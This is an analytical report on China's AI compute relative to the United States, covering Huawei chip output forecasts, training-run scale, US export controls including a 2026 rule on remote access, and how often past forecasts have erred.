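Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that the world's AI compute will grow more than tenfold between early 2026 and 2031, from 30 to about 370 gigawatts. If China's compute only quadrupled while the world's grew that much, China's share would fall by more than half. For Wu to be right, China would have to far exceed its own target.

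China's total compute may well exceed current projections for 2030, because earlier projections were far too low. IDC expected 2,782 exaFLOP per second by 2028, according to Tao's article on Chinese compute centres. The official count had already reached 88 percent of that by July 2026. Some of the difference may come from a broader official definition, but IDC probably also missed some real growth.

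Europe 2031 projects that China's share of compute will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent, but it measures compute by electricity use. This overstates China's share of computing capacity because Chinese chips do less arithmetic per watt. The 11 percent in gigawatts is only about 5 percent in H100 equivalents (H100e), and at the same ratio 15 percent would be less than 7 percent. The share would be even lower if American chips keep improving faster than Chinese ones.

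Morgan Stanley projects that China will supply 76 percent of its own AI chips by 2030, up from 33 percent in 2024, according to Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*. This is a forecast of independence from foreign suppliers, which China could achieve simply by importing less. The bank expects the whole Chinese market to be worth $51 billion in 2030, little more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter of 2026.

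Money is unlikely to be the main limit. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that China has drafted a plan for a $295 billion national network of AI data centres in which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese. If half the money went on chips, and 80 percent of that half on Ascends at $20,000 each, the plan would pay for 5.9 million Ascends, or about 3 million H100e. That is three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028, the plan's target year. James also warns that chip production could delay the plan.

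### What past errors would do to the gap

Huawei made about four times as many chips in 2025 as a US official had forecast that June. If Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 were equally far off, Huawei would make 48 to 72 million H100e, or about half to three-quarters of what Nvidia makes in 2028. But Nvidia will have had two more years to grow. At 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new capacity worldwide, Huawei's share in 2030 would be between

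48 ÷ (100 × 2.5²) ≈ 8% and 72 ÷ (100 × 2.5²) ≈ 12%

The share is much larger if Nvidia grows more slowly:

| Nvidia's yearly growth after 2028 | Nvidia's output in 2030 (H100e) | Huawei's share at 12–18 million | Huawei's share at 48–72 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 625 million | 2–3% | 8–12% |
| 1.7-fold | 289 million | 4–6% | 17–25% |
| 1.25-fold | 156 million | 8–12% | 31–46% |
| None | 100 million | 12–18% | 48–72% |

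The second row roughly matches Dean's expectations. He thought a wafer shortage would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With chips still becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year, compute would grow about 1.7-fold. Europe 2031 is more pessimistic and projects that a shortage of EUV lithography machines will slow growth in the world's installed gigawatts from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. More efficient chips would make compute grow faster than gigawatts, so the third row is probably too low for Nvidia unless efficiency also stalls.

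Forecasts of American capacity differ widely. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) projects 118 gigawatts for the United States and a substantial lead over China through 2030. Europe 2031's figures imply about 250 gigawatts for the United States in 2031. If the 118 gigawatts is for 2030, a year's growth explains only a small part of the difference.

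A fourfold error in the 2030 scenario is also less plausible than it was in 2025. The scenario is already optimistic, and four times its 600,000 HBM wafers a month would be 2.4 million, more than all the DRAM wafers it assumes China can start. To exceed the scenario fourfold, Huawei would need much better yields, more compute per gigabyte, or a lot of slower or foreign memory. The American side is a larger source of uncertainty in the projected ratio. Moving from the top row of the table to the bottom one raises Huawei's share more than sixfold with no change in Huawei's output.

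Adding other American and Chinese chip designers would probably widen the gap. McGuire estimated that Google's 2025 chips had 34 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Under his high assumptions for Huawei, chips from its Chinese rival Cambricon would have had only 12 percent as much as Huawei's.

### From a million chips to a training run

A million H100e running for 100 days at 35 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would do

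10^6 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. This is six times the estimate for Grok 4 and about 140 times the central estimate for Kimi K3. But it would require one developer to get every chip that Huawei made with Chinese HBM in 2028, and to use them for nothing else for more than three months.

| Chips in one run | H100e | FLOP in 100 days |
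|---|---|---|
| Enough for Kimi K3's estimated pre-training | 7,000 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | 50,500 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Huawei's Horinger site in early 2028, as Epoch AI projects | 141,000 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| A quarter of 3 million imported H200s | 750,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Huawei's 2028 output with Chinese HBM | 1,000,000 | 3.0 × 10^27 |

K3's run would have needed about 0.2 percent of the roughly 3.5 million H100e now in China. The largest Chinese run could grow tenfold without any new chips if one developer got ten times as many of the existing ones. So a projection of China's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest run.

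China's chips are spread among many owners. Blablová and Rahman argued in 2025 that this fragmentation, along with frequent defects, made large training runs on Chinese chips much harder, though not impossible. One participant in the CloudMatrix discussion calculated that Huawei had parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, enough to match OpenAI's Abilene site if they all went into one system, but he thought Huawei was much more likely to sell them piecemeal. McGuire's example of 3 million H200s has the same problem. An equal split among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would give each company 750,000, still enough for a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote.

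The Chinese government could change this. According to ServerNews, it wants clusters of 100,000 AI chips, which would match the second row of the table if the chips are 950DTs. Its plan to link computing centres across the country would help less because long-distance connections are slow. Huawei's largest planned system for 2027 links 15,488 chips, so even a cluster of 100,000 would have to divide its work among several such systems.

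Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so American compute is becoming more concentrated. If that continues and Chinese chips stay dispersed, the gap between the two countries' largest runs could widen even if the gap between their totals stayed the same.

### Which assumptions fail most often

Most projections assume that policy will not change, and this assumption has failed more often than any other. Washington has made six major changes to its chip controls since October 2022, tightening them in some cases and loosening them in others, and a projection to the end of 2030 has to cover another four years. Beijing also changed course when it began blocking chips that Washington was willing to sell.

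The latest change, which restricts remote access to chips, shows how much a single rule can affect. It took effect on November 19, 2026, three days after its release for public inspection. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million on the regulatory scale of speed times bit length, and it covers a single site or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800:

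12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

In 100 days, that many H100s could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or two-thirds of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The limit therefore rules out frontier training on unlicensed chips, unless a developer can combine many unlinked sites. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States.

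Chinese companies rented about a million H100e abroad at the end of 2025, a third of all the compute they could use. If they lost all of it, they would lose more compute than Huawei makes in a year. Projections that counted rented chips are now out of date. These include Dean's, which treated half of the compute owned in the "rest of the world" as Chinese, largely because so much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. It isn't clear how much China will lose, because BIS could grant licences and is taking comments on the rule until January 2027. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It thinks Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas.

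Even specialists in export controls would have struggled to foresee this rule. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

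Policymakers also react to Chinese progress, so a forecast can contribute to policy changes that make it wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was mapping Chinese rentals after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them. The rule came three months later. But according to McGuire, worry that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor had helped persuade Washington to loosen its controls in December 2025 and allow H200 sales. Even someone who correctly predicted China's progress couldn't have been sure whether Washington would respond by tightening its controls or loosening them.

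More restrictions seem likely for now. Nanos and colleagues expect further legislation. According to Tao's report in the Global Times, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. A trade deal could loosen the controls instead. If Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in a year, they would provide three times the compute that Epoch AI expects in 2028 from Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

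The assumption of tight enforcement is also doubtful. Researchers' central forecast for smuggling in 2025 was perhaps fifty times too low, and Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC that it had no legal right to buy. Epoch AI handles this reasonably well by presenting output without smuggled memory as a baseline and then adding a very large amount of smuggling. Actual output will probably be above the baseline.

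Stockpiles have caused fewer forecasting errors, but large ones. They account for most of the underestimate of Huawei's output in 2025, and they let Chinese factories keep running after the 2022 equipment controls. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should run out around the end of 2026, so this error can't recur on the same scale unless China builds a new reserve.

Forecasts of American growth have the best record so far. Dean's was close, though CNAS underestimated American suppliers when it expected the chip market to grow only 30 percent a year. But none of these forecasts has yet been tested against a slowdown, and growth of 2.5-fold a year can't last indefinitely. As the table of Nvidia's growth rates shows, the assumed rate of American growth could distort a projection of Huawei's share more than any other assumption.

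### Controls that take years to work

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* lists five assumptions behind US AI policy, the first being that chip controls will sharply limit China's own chip production and widen the American lead. Whether that looks right depends heavily on when it is judged. A ban on selling finished chips affects buyers as soon as deliveries stop, while factories cut off from new chipmaking machines can keep using the ones they have. SMIC was still adding 7-nanometre capacity three years after the 2022 controls.

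The effect becomes clearer when competitors move to machines that China can't buy. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. In 2028 Nvidia plans to stack two layers of much finer circuits, which would give it over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for SMIC's next process, and widen the gap from twofold to nearly fourfold. If this argument is right, some of the 2022 forecasts that China would fall far behind were wrong mainly about timing, and they will look more accurate after 2027.

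Forecasts of Huawei's output may also become more accurate. Once the foreign memory is gone, output will depend more on CXMT's factories, which analysts can track more easily than hidden stockpiles. But CXMT has to increase its HBM wafer production twentyfold in three years. If it falls a year behind schedule, the average number of wafers available for Huawei's 2028 chips drops from about 60,000 a month to 32,000, which nearly halves the estimate. Getting ahead of schedule would raise the estimate by just as much.

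China's replacements for foreign machines also take years to arrive. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses the history of ASML to judge how fast China might copy its EUV machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines will make much difference before 2030, while Metaculus forecasters gave a Chinese company at least an 80 percent chance of marketing one before 2033. Both could be right, because a machine that goes on sale in 2032 can't help Huawei in 2030. A projection could therefore be accurate for 2030 and a very poor guide to 2033. The forecaster who defended AI 2027 thought China had "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it mastered EUV while American companies ran short of electricity.

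Huawei's other long-term hope is to stack its own logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend until 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies. If 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of large AI dies would work, and only about 1 percent of two-die stacks would have two good dies. Huawei could improve those odds by testing the dies before joining them or by using smaller ones.

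Most of the machines for joining the dies aren't under US export controls, and Chinese companies appear to be buying them quickly. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one important type, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Not all of those machines are for stacking logic. But if Washington restricts the machines later, Chinese factories may already have enough of them to keep operating for years, as they did with lithography machines in 2022.
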